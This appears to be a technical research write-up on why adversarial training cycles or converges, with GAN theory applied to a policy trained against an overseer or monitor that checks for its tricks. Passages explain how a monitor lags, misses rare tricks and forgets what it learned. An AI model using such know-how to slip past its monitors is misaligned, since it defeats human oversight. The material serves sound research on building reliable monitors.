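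Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to full-sized GANs. They assume that the generator can reproduce the data and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and prove convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. In their experiments on large image collections, training without a penalty soon collapsed to a few kinds of picture, while a penalty on real images kept it stable. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) repeats the two-weight analysis for a newer loss and again finds that training circles without a penalty and converges locally with one. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) report in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that the penalised version converges locally at any timescale ratio.

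Earlier research proved that GAN training converges locally without the penalty when the data spread smoothly over the whole space of possible samples. The Dirac-GAN represents the opposite case, where the data fill only a thin slice of that space, as natural images probably do.

In the two-weight model, the penalty stabilizes training by pulling the overseer's bias back to zero whenever the policy gives no reason for it. The trained overseer then has no bias against either trick and has to start from scratch if the policy drifts. This doesn't matter to GAN developers, who usually discard the discriminator after training. It is a problem for developers who want to keep the overseer as a monitor, because the stability comes partly from erasing what the overseer learned.

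### Recurrence among mixed strategies

The xy game also describes a contest between players who randomise. Suppose the policy uses trick A with probability p and trick B otherwise, while the overseer has time to check for only one trick and checks for A with probability q. The overseer scores +1 if it checks for the right trick and −1 if not. Its average score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is xy with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. Game theorists call this matching pennies. At its equilibrium, both players choose A or B with equal probability.

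Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a broad family of learning rules for such games, called "follow the regularized leader", in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). Each player adds up what every option would have earned so far, then plays the mix of options that maximises this total minus a fixed penalty on extreme choices. They proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every run is recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties. The regularisation doesn't damp the cycling, because the penalty stays the same size while the payoff totals keep accumulating.

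The proof combines two facts about the differences between the players' payoff totals. First, a cloud of nearby starting points keeps its volume as it moves, because a player's payoffs depend on the opponent's mixture and not on the player's own, so the cloud can't shrink to a point. Second, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so the cloud can't escape to infinity. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started.

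Meanwhile, both players are learning well by the usual standard, regret, which is the average amount a player would have gained by using the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Under these rules, regret falls in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does. The overseer's learning curve can therefore look healthy even while the two models cycle endlessly. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players do abandon any options that no equilibrium uses, and cycle only among the rest. In a contest between a policy and an overseer, the weakest tricks would disappear for good, while the ones worth using would keep coming back.

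### Cycles that attract, and cycles in well-behaved games

The circles of xy are fragile, since a slight change to f can turn them into spirals. One might hope that the irregularities of a real training problem would break them up. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that irregularities can instead create a cycle that pulls training in. One of their examples adds a small term to the xy game:

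f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Close to the origin this rate is positive, so the pair moves outwards, and far away it is negative on average, so the pair moves back. Over a full turn at distance r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3, and runs that start inside or outside that distance end up near a circle of radius 1.15.

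The two gradients are never both zero on this circle, so it contains no solution of any kind. Against a best-responding overseer, the policy's best choice would be x = 0, but training carries the policy through x = 0 twice per lap without stopping. Hsieh and colleagues call such a set a spurious attractor. They prove that it traps a wide range of methods, including alternating, optimistic and multi-step updates, with high probability if training starts nearby and the steps are small enough. The popular optimiser Adam also failed in their tests.

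Another of their examples has a stable solution near x = 0.08, y = 0.4, but it is surrounded by a cycle that repels training. Runs that start outside the cycle are very unlikely to cross it. The examples have only two variables, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such attractors occur in full-scale GANs.

A natural response is to look for conditions under which cycles can't happen. One candidate is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A loss h satisfies it if, for some constant C and every x,

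h(x) − (lowest value of h) ≤ C · (size of the gradient at x)².

The gradient can therefore be small only where the loss is already close to its lowest value. The loss has no flat spots or false minima, though it need not be bowl-shaped, and gradient descent on it converges exponentially fast. A two-sided PL condition on f requires this property of the policy's loss for every fixed overseer, and of the overseer's objective for every fixed policy. Either model would then learn its best response quickly if the other stayed fixed.

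Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructed a smooth function that satisfies the two-sided condition and has a single resting point, a Nash equilibrium, yet training on it can still circle forever. Near the origin the function is about 0.13x² + xy − 0.13y², and training spirals in. Further out, Mourrat changes the function so that a fourth-power measure of distance stays constant during training, and every run that starts there follows a closed loop. The result holds even if the function is strongly convex in x, meaning that the policy's loss is bowl-shaped for every overseer.

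The proof covers players that move continuously and at equal speeds. Mourrat expects the same result for finite steps but leaves the proof to later work. Modified versions in which one player moves much faster than the other are known to converge. So a developer can't assume that joint training will converge just because each model's own learning problem is easy, but the counterexample isn't evidence against making the overseer learn much faster than the policy.

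Randomising over many strategies doesn't guarantee convergence either. In *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026), Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien replaced each player with a whole distribution of strategies and added random noise to keep the distributions spread out. This game has a unique equilibrium, and researchers had hoped that the noise would tame the cycles. For the function

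f(x, y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12,

they proved that the distributions keep circling if the coupling α is strong and the noise is weak.

### Rotation and rock-paper-scissors

Cycling can also arise when every strategy loses to some other strategy, whatever the training rule. Rock loses to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock, so a player who always switches to the best reply will cycle through all three forever. The same happens in the checking game if each model can only hold one pure strategy at a time. The policy uses A, the overseer checks for A, the policy switches to B, and the overseer switches to checking for B.

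The two kinds of cycling need different remedies. In the xy game with y limited to values between −1 and 1, an overseer with no lag would always choose y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. The policy would then be minimizing Phi(x) = |x| and would move to within a step of zero. Removing the lag therefore stops the rotation in this game, but it doesn't stop the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, where every reply is already a best response and the only stable outcome is a mixture of strategies.

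*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same set of agents is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the difference in ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Training against the latest opponent works well in a transitive game, because an agent that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, the same training can go on indefinitely without making the agent any stronger overall.

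The theorem doesn't cover GANs or, strictly speaking, a policy and its judge, because the two players have different roles. The distinction still seems useful for the policy and judge. A judge that learns to multiply gets better against every policy that makes arithmetic mistakes, which resembles a rise in rating. But if it learns to mark down long answers, it becomes easier to fool with short ones, and correcting for this may bring the long answers back. Matches between saved checkpoints can show which pattern dominates.

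### Why averaging is awkward for neural networks

In the xy game, the players' average position over a full circle is exactly the equilibrium. More generally, when payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, a strategy earns the same against the opponent's average strategy as it does on average against the opponent's past strategies. So if both players have low regret, neither could gain much against the other's average, and the two averages are close to an equilibrium. Many convergence theorems rely on this. For example, the method that Nan and colleagues analyse returns the average of all its iterates, not the last one.

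A neural network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of many checkpoints doesn't average their behaviour. The function that Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien used shows that averaging can fail badly. Without noise, its cycle is close to a circle of radius 2, and the average position is the origin. But with the overseer at zero, x = 0 is a local maximum of the policy's loss, and with the policy at zero, y = 0 is a local minimum of the overseer's objective, so either player would gain from any small move. Hsieh and colleagues likewise plot averages that settle at points where the gradients aren't zero. They also show that averaging inside each update, so that a model moves only part of the way, amounts to using a smaller step size, so it is no substitute.

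Developers can average behaviour instead, by keeping many checkpoints and choosing one at random for each answer. This helps a policy little, because a random checkpoint from the xy cycle leans towards A half the time and towards B half the time, so most answers still contain a trick even though x is zero on average. It makes more sense for an overseer, because a panel of past versions can include some that still penalise A and others that penalise B. If the panel simply averages its scores, though, opposite biases may cancel, so developers may have to use the most suspicious score and accept more false alarms. They also have to store and run every member of the panel. It takes less compute to run one overseer and keep earlier policies' outputs in its training data, in a replay buffer.

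## How much faster must the overseer learn than the policy?

In the xy game, an overseer that always stayed at its best response would stop the rotation. A real overseer takes finite steps towards a best response that shifts whenever the policy changes, so it always lags somewhat. The lag depends on how fast the overseer learns relative to the policy, and for a well-behaved overseer a short calculation gives an upper limit on it.

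### A limit on the lag

Suppose f is strongly concave in y for every policy, with curvature at least μ. The overseer's objective is then a single hill that curves downwards in every direction, and the best response is at the top. Let ℓ be the maximum rate at which the gradients of f can change, which is also an upper limit on the curvature. The condition number κ = ℓ/μ measures how uneven the hill can be. At κ = 1 the hill is perfectly round, while at κ = 1,000 it can be a long ridge, steep across and almost flat along the top.

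The steepest direction limits the overseer's step size b, since steps larger than 2/ℓ can overshoot the top by more each time. With the safer choice b = 1/ℓ, each step reduces the remaining distance to the top by at least 1/κ of that distance.

Meanwhile, the policy moves the top. If the policy's gradient is never larger than G and the timescale ratio is r, one policy step covers at most G/(rℓ). Lin and colleagues prove that the best response moves at most κ times as far as the policy does. Together, these facts give

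new lag ≤ (1 − 1/κ) · old lag + κG/(rℓ).

The lag can grow only until the two effects balance, which happens when lag/κ = κG/(rℓ). Since ℓ = κμ, the lag settles at or below

κG / (rμ).

If κ = 10, μ = 1 and G = 1, then ℓ = 10. When the overseer and policy learn at equal speeds, each policy step can shift the best response by 1 and each overseer step closes a tenth of the lag, so the lag can reach 10. When the overseer learns 100 times as fast as the policy, each policy step shifts the best response by at most 0.01, and the limit on the lag falls to 0.1. An overseer that starts with more lag than the limit halves the excess about every seven steps.

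This is a worst case, because the policy's gradient usually shrinks near a resting point and the lag shrinks with it. But even a lag of 0.1 may be too much. The gradient the policy receives can differ from the slope of Phi by up to ℓ times the lag, which is κ²G/r. With κ = 10 and r = 100, this error can be as large as G, so the policy might get no useful direction. Limiting the error to a tenth of G requires r = 1,000. This is one way to see why κ² appears in the theorems about convergence from any starting point.

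### A resting point that needs a fast overseer

Lag does the most damage where only the overseer's reply keeps the policy in place. An example is

f(x, y) = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y².

The overseer's best response is y = 2x, which gives Phi(x) = x²/2, so the origin is a local minimax point. But if y stays at 0, the policy can lower f by moving away from the origin in either direction. The policy's gradient is −3x + 2y, so when x is positive, the policy moves back toward the origin only if y is above 1.5x, which is three quarters of the overseer's best response.

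Suppose x starts at 0.1 and y at 0, with both step sizes at 0.1. After one simultaneous update, x is 0.13 and y is 0.02, far short of the 0.195 needed. In this run y stays below x, and both grow without limit. If the policy's steps are ten times smaller, x climbs only to about 0.12 before the overseer catches up, and then x falls to zero.

The exact threshold comes from the players' velocities, which are 3x − 2y for the policy and r(2x − y) for the overseer. With two variables, small deviations die out if the matrix of these coefficients has a negative trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) and a positive determinant (their product). Here the trace is 3 − r and the determinant is r, which is always positive, so the origin is stable once the ratio r exceeds 3.

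| Ratio r | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the origin | Shrinkage per step if b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, twice | runs away | none |
| 3 | ±1.73i | circles | none |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 1.94i | spirals in | 0.12% |
| 9 | −3, twice | converges without rotation | 0.33% |
| 100 | −1.04 and −95.96 | the policy slowly follows the slope of Phi | 0.01% |

In the last column, the overseer's step size is fixed, since it has an upper limit, and the policy's step size is reduced to raise the ratio. Convergence is fastest at a ratio of 9 and takes about 30 times as long at 100.

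For any quadratic in two variables, the trace is −f_xx + r·f_yy and the determinant is r(f_xy² − f_xx·f_yy). At a strict local minimax point, the determinant is positive for every r, and f_yy is negative, so a large enough r makes the trace negative. If the overseer is at a maximum but the policy is at a maximum of Phi, the determinant is negative for every r. No ratio can then make the point stable, which is good because developers would not want training to stop there.

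Points where the overseer is at a local minimum of its own objective are more worrying, because a slow overseer can settle at one. Fiez and Ratliff give an example in four variables, and two of these form, up to scale, the game

f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2.

At x = 0, the overseer would gain from any move away from y = 0. Yet the trace is r − 2 and the determinant is 2r, so the origin attracts training whenever r is below 2. A second simulated four-variable game has the same curvatures at the origin but has Nash equilibria elsewhere. Training settled at the origin with a ratio of 0.75 but reached a Nash equilibrium with ratios of 5 and 12.

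### From an unlimited ratio to a finite threshold

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel et al. (2017) proposed separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator and proved that GAN training then converges under certain assumptions. For a fixed generator, the discriminator must converge to a best response, at least locally, and this response must change smoothly with the generator. The generator must also converge when it faces these responses. The gradients must not change abruptly, which excludes networks built from ReLU units, and the weights must stay bounded. Both learning rates shrink towards zero, but the generator's shrinks faster, so the ratio of the discriminator's rate to the generator's grows without limit. For equal rates, the available proofs showed only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

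Heusel and colleagues call the end point a local Nash equilibrium, but their proof establishes something closer to a local minimax point. The quadratic with a threshold of 3 meets their assumptions near the origin, even though the origin is not a Nash equilibrium of that game.

Their experiments used fixed learning rates instead of shrinking ones. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in the same paper. FID measures how much real and generated images differ in the mean and covariance of their features from an image-recognition network, so lower is better. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

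| Model and images | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | Ratio | FID | FID with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 objects | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN house numbers | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 objects | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
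| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates gave better images in all six comparisons, but in the four DCGAN runs the discriminator had the smaller rate, by a factor of up to 50. Heusel and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theory, because what matters is how much the generator's updates disturb the discriminator, which also depends on the networks, the losses and the size of the gradients. For example, if you rescale a network's weights so that each has ten times the effect on the output, its gradients also grow tenfold, and a plain gradient step at the same learning rate changes the output 100 times as much. A ratio of 0.02 between two learning rates is therefore weak evidence of which player adapts faster.

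The results are still weak evidence that a faster discriminator helps. Tuning two learning rates allows more combinations than tuning one, so some improvement was likely whichever player ended up with the higher rate. Separate rates made no difference in BEGAN, another GAN, whose training rule already keeps the two players' losses in balance.

Jin and colleagues proved that, as the ratio tends to infinity, the stable resting points are exactly the strict local minimax points. Fiez and Ratliff point out that an equivalent result was long known in research on physical systems with fast and slow parts. In the limit, the policy's eigenvalues match the curvature of Phi, as if the overseer responded instantly, and the overseer's eigenvalues grow in proportion to the ratio.

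No developer can use an infinite ratio, since the policy would never move. Fiez and Ratliff proved that a point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. They assume that the relevant curvatures are not zero, and the guarantee covers only training that starts near the point. They also show how to compute the threshold from the curvatures at the point. This is useful for small games, but developers would have to know the point already, and for a neural network the matrices would be far too large.

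Raising the ratio further doesn't always help. In the Dirac-GAN, the GAN with two weights, the slowest deviation dies out at these rates for a fixed policy speed:

| Gradient penalty | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

With the weaker penalty, a ratio of 8 converges faster than 16, even though training still oscillates before it converges. With the stronger penalty, any increase above 1 slows convergence. Fiez and Ratliff then trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and penalties of 1 and 10, and repeated each run three times. They report that a higher ratio can substantially improve stability and image quality, and that the ratio and the penalty also trade off against each other in these experiments.

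### How the ratio depends on the condition number

A threshold that differs from point to point is hard to use when choosing step sizes. Lin and colleagues give step sizes that work from any starting point, provided that f is strongly concave in y and the overseer's weights stay within a bounded region. The overseer uses b = 1/ℓ and the policy uses a = 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ), so the overseer's step size is 16(κ + 1)² times the policy's, or 1,936 times when κ = 10. With policy steps this small, the overseer's best response moves slowly enough that one overseer step per policy step is enough, whereas earlier methods brought the overseer close to its best response before every policy step.

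After a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², training has visited at least one policy where the slope of Phi is below ε. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is such a point, or that the overseer has stopped changing substantially when the policy is almost stationary. This is a serious gap for developers who want to deploy the final overseer as a monitor.

Near a resting point, a much smaller ratio can be enough. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, proved that a ratio above κ is sufficient there and that some games need it. Their hard case is

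f(x, y) = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²,

where L plays the part of ℓ. The trace is L − rμ, which is negative only if r is above L/μ = κ. The quadratic with a threshold of 3 fits the same rule, since its largest curvature is 3 and the overseer's is 1.

Once the ratio reaches 2κ, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the ratio, so raising it further slows training. Li and colleagues tested this on random quadratic games with κ = 100. At a ratio of 20,000, f rose for about the first 1,000 steps while the overseer caught up with an almost stationary policy, and the policy improved only after that. A ratio well below 2κ gave the fastest convergence in one game and divergence in another.

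They also trained WGAN-GP models on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with the discriminator's step size fixed at 0.001. The generator learned faster and ended closer to the real data with a step size of 0.001 than with 0.0001 or 0.00001. So a particular pair of networks may do well at equal step sizes, although no theorem guarantees it.

Given the gap between κ and κ², it was unclear whether convergence from any starting point required the larger ratio. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, Ha (2026) answered this question for overseers whose objective satisfies the PL condition, which allows many equally good best responses.

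Ha proves that if the ratio is below a certain constant times κ², there are games in which the slope of Phi stays large at every step, even with exact gradients. In the basic version of these games, the policy has two variables, u, and Phi is half the squared length of u, so shrinking u to zero minimizes Phi. Two of the overseer's variables determine the gradient that the policy receives. When the overseer is at its best response, this gradient points directly away from zero, so descent shrinks u. On the cycle that Ha constructs, the gradient has the right size but is rotated by a quarter turn, so u moves around a circle and never gets shorter. The overseer's remaining variables keep it from reaching its best response, and training that starts near the cycle converges to it.

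Ha starts with the cycle at equal speeds, as in Mourrat's example, then rescales the overseer's variables so that training at ratio r follows the same path. This raises the condition number roughly in proportion to √r, so an overseer with condition number κ can get stuck in such a cycle at ratios up to about κ². The PL condition is weaker than strong concavity, so the result doesn't show that a strongly concave overseer needs a ratio that high.

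Raising the ratio r above κ² slows progress because the policy's steps are r times smaller than the overseer's. Ha constructs a long, gentle slope on which the policy needs a number of steps proportional to r/ε². A ratio of order κ² is therefore the best fixed choice for this class of games. The proof covers step sizes that stay constant or shrink on a schedule set in advance, and Ha leaves open whether other schedules could do better.

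### What noise costs

Developers estimate gradients from batches of examples, so each overseer step also contains a random error. In the earlier example, the overseer had a step size of 0.1. In a direction where its curvature is 1, a gradient error with a standard deviation of 1 keeps the overseer wandering around its best response with a standard deviation of about 0.23, even if the policy doesn't change. This is more than twice the lag that a ratio of 100 allowed. Smaller overseer steps reduce the wandering, which slowing the policy alone doesn't do, but the policy then has to slow down as well to keep the same ratio.

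Ha traces how such errors reach the policy. Suppose noise shifts the overseer's target by δ. While the overseer adjusts, it gives the policy a slightly wrong gradient, which displaces the policy by about κδ/r. Because the policy moves slowly, undoing this displacement takes roughly r/κ² times as long as creating it did. A higher ratio makes each displacement smaller but longer-lasting, so it can't eliminate the effect of the noise.

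Leaving out constants, GDA needs about

κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴

steps to bring the slope of Phi down to ε, where σ is the size of the gradient noise. With κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100 million. Large batches are one remedy. The theorem of Lin and colleagues uses 48κσ²/ε² samples per step, which comes to 48,000 for the same numbers.

Smoothed-AGDA, a method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces both terms. Its bound is about κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴, or 1,000 and 1 million in this example. The method adds an anchor z, which trails behind the policy, and a penalty for moving away from it:

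f(x, y) + (p/2)(x − z)².

With a large enough p, the policy's loss is bowl-shaped while the anchor is fixed. This keeps the policy from moving too far before the overseer updates, so the two can learn at similar speeds. The anchor moves gradually towards the policy, and in the general theory only the anchor has to be slow.

In the quadratic game with a threshold of 3, setting p = 4 raises the policy's own curvature from −3 to +1. If the policy, the overseer and the anchor all move at the same speed, all three eigenvalues are −1, so training converges. Plain GDA diverges at equal speeds, and even at its best ratio of 9 it converges only a third as fast for the same overseer step size. The penalty doesn't change the resting point, since it is zero when x = z.

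Ha also cites Pan and Li (2026), who show that without noise, no method based on gradients alone can improve on the order κ/ε² for this class of games. Momentum methods can reduce the noise term's dependence on ε, but they need further assumptions about the individual samples.

### When the overseer has no reachable best response

All the finite ratios above depend on κ, and a neural-network overseer may not have a useful κ. If some direction of y has no curvature, then μ = 0 and the limit on the lag is infinite. The PL condition allows for directions that have no effect at all, which are harmless because the overseer doesn't need to move along them, so the trouble comes from directions that have only a slight effect.

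Rare misbehaviour probably creates such directions. Suppose one of the overseer's weights detects a trick that appears in half of the policy's answers, and another detects one that appears in 1 in 1,000. Because f is an average over answers, the rare trick contributes only a small part of it, and the curvature for the second weight is roughly 500 times smaller. If the two tricks are otherwise alike, κ is at least 500 and κ² is at least 250,000. The overseer could then be close to its best response on common tricks when it has barely begun to learn the rare ones, and this gap would hardly lower its average score. Showing the overseer more examples of rare tricks would even out the curvatures. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight, would also do this to some extent.

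If f is only known to be concave in y, with no minimum curvature, Lin and colleagues still prove convergence, but to a weaker kind of stationary point and with a ratio that grows like 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.1 and every other constant equal to 1, their step sizes give a ratio of about 41 million, which is too large for any practical training run.

Some games, such as the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, have no best response for the discriminator to approach. The Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues at ratio r are ±0.5√r·i, so a faster discriminator only makes the pair circle faster. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that the discriminator has a stable point to converge to. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction and lowers κ, but it also moves the best response towards smaller weights. An overseer with heavy weight decay may keep up with the policy easily because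 it can learn little.

An overseer may also be unable to reach its best response, even when one exists. Suppose the overseer chooses y to maximize f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1 and the policy at x = 0.4. An overseer that starts at y = 0 never reaches its best response, y = 1, at any learning speed, because its gradient points down. The theorems also require the best response to change smoothly with the policy, but in this game it jumps from 1 to 0 as x rises past 0.5. Real overseers could get stuck in the same way if catching a new kind of fault takes a strategy far from the current one and small steps toward it bring no improvement.

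Developers can't compute κ for a model with billions of weights, but they can check whether the overseer is lagging by freezing the policy and training the overseer further. If they train a copy of the current overseer instead of starting from scratch, a small gain is only weak evidence that the overseer was keeping up, because the copy may be stuck at the same local optimum.

### Smaller policy steps or more overseer updates

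Once the overseer's step size is near its ceiling, developers can raise its relative speed by shrinking the policy's steps or by giving the overseer several updates per policy update. Lin and colleagues show that the curvature of Phi can reach 2κℓ, which is 200 with the lag calculation's values of κ = 10 and ℓ = 10. The policy's step size should therefore be about 1/200, even against a perfect overseer. The ratio of the overseer's step size to the policy's is then 20, and the limit on the lag is 0.5.

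Shrinking the policy's steps fivefold brings the limit down to 0.1. Four overseer updates per policy update achieve slightly better, because each one removes another tenth of the remaining gap:

0.9⁴ · 0.05 / (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.095,

where 0.05 is the furthest that one policy step can move the best response. To cover the same distance, the policy with small steps needs five updates and the overseer also needs five. With extra overseer updates, the totals are one and four. The advantage grows as the target gets stricter, since the lag shrinks exponentially with the number of overseer updates but only in inverse proportion to the ratio.

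The saving matters most when policy updates take a lot of compute, as they do for language models that must write whole answers before each update. But the calculation assumes exact gradients. If the overseer makes all its extra updates on the same small batch of answers, it may memorise them instead of approaching its best response to the policy as a whole. Generating fresh answers avoids this but uses some of the compute saved.

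If the overseer's step size is still below its ceiling, raising it takes less computation than adding updates. In the WGAN-GP runs of Heusel and colleagues, one version used equal learning rates and gave the discriminator five updates per generator update, while the other gave it one update at three times the rate. The second version produced better images in slightly less time, reaching its best CIFAR-10 result after 700 minutes, compared with 800 for the first. Fiez and Ratliff also note that extra discriminator updates require more gradient computations, and that a higher learning rate could often achieve the same effect. But larger steps also make the overseer fluctuate more at random, whereas extra updates at the same step size do not.

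## Can the overseer become too strong to teach the policy anything?

With enough extra updates, an overseer can get very close to its best response, and the policy's gradient then matches the slope of Phi. This only helps if Phi has a slope. In the original GAN, Phi is often flat because a well-trained discriminator can separate real images from generated ones perfectly, and can still do so after a small change to the generator.

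### Perfect discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced very good images.

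Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is geometric. A generator turns a short list of random numbers into a long list of pixel values. The one in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) turns 128 random numbers into 3,072 pixel values, so its images can fill at most a 128-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. Real images probably lie close to a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any area, just as two curves drawn at random on paper may cross but won't share a stretch. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator then exists. It outputs 1 for practically every real image and 0 for practically every generated one, and it is constant around nearly all of them, so its gradient there is zero.

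*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example with one generator weight, θ. The real data lie along a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces the same line at position θ. Unless θ is exactly 0, the two lines don't touch, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence has its maximum value, log 2. Phi is therefore −log 4 + 2 log 2 = 0 at both θ = 100 and θ = 0.01. It drops to −1.39 only at θ = 0, and gradient descent can't find that point because Phi is constant everywhere else.

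Real discriminators are never quite perfect, but the gradient still shrinks as they improve. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if a discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε),

where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. In their DCGAN tests, the gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. Developers who use this loss have to choose between an undertrained discriminator with an inaccurate gradient and a well-trained one with almost no gradient.

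### What the non-saturating loss repairs

Part of the problem comes from the formula for the loss. A discriminator computes an unbounded score, the logit s, and converts it to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The generator's original loss, called the saturating loss, is log(1 − D), and its slope with respect to s has size D. This slope approaches zero as the discriminator becomes more confident that an image is generated. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this in 2014 and proposed that the generator instead minimise −log D, called the non-saturating loss, whose slope has size 1 − D.

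| Logit s | Probability D | Slope of the original loss | Slope of the non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

At s = −5 the non-saturating loss gives a slope about 150 times as large. But the generator's gradient is this slope multiplied by the rate at which s changes with the image, and the new loss doesn't repair that second factor. Apart from its sign, the gradient of −log D is the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator both are almost zero, so small errors in the network determine their ratio.

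Arjovsky and Bottou model these errors as independent Gaussian noise. Each component of the update then follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and averaging over more samples doesn't make it less noisy. They concede that full independence is too strong an assumption. In their DCGAN tests, though, the gradients of −log D grew larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, and the resulting updates made the images worse. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) likewise describes the loss as widely used but contributing to unstable, oscillating training.

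The new loss also changes the game, since the generator no longer minimises f. Against the best discriminator, its gradient is that of

KL(q, p) − 2 · JS(q, p),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the generator's distribution q is from the data p. The JS term has the wrong sign and pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises unrealistic images but barely penalises leaving out whole kinds of real ones.

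### Limiting steepness instead of training

In the example with two lines, an unrestricted discriminator can learn a score that is flat around each line and changes only in the gap between them, where there are no samples. Arjovsky and Bottou's first remedy was to add noise to both real and generated images, which spreads them out until they overlap. The best discriminator's gradient then pulls generated images towards nearby real ones. But the result depends on the amount of noise, so they also proposed measuring the difference between the distributions by the Wasserstein distance.

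The Wasserstein GAN puts this into practice by preventing sudden jumps in its discriminator's score. The discriminator, called a critic, can output any number instead of a probability, and f is its average score on real samples minus its average score on generated ones. A Lipschitz constraint requires that the scores of two samples differ by no more than the distance between them. The critic that best separates the two lines is then a ramp with a slope of 1. Phi becomes |θ|, so the generator receives a gradient of the same size at θ = 100 and at θ = 0.01.

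The difference is also large when the distributions overlap slightly. If two bell curves each have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 4 units apart, the best ordinary discriminator has a logit of −8 at the centre of the generated curve. The gradient of the original loss there is about 0.0013, while the best Wasserstein critic has a gradient of 1.

Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that developers "can (and should)" train the critic to optimality, and they give it five updates per generator update. The critic's objective then also measures progress. In their experiments, it fell as the images improved, whereas the ordinary discriminator's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum even as they improved. They warn that the objective's scale depends on the critic, which makes it hard to compare runs with different critics. Training also sometimes became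 unstable when the critic used momentum or a high learning rate.

The constraint is hard to enforce on a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to enforce it. Gulrajani and colleagues found that critics with clipped weights learn overly simple functions, and that in a 12-layer network the gradients either exploded or vanished at each of the three clipping limits they tried.

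They proposed a gradient penalty instead. At random points on straight lines between real and generated samples, the critic pays

10 · (steepness − 1)².

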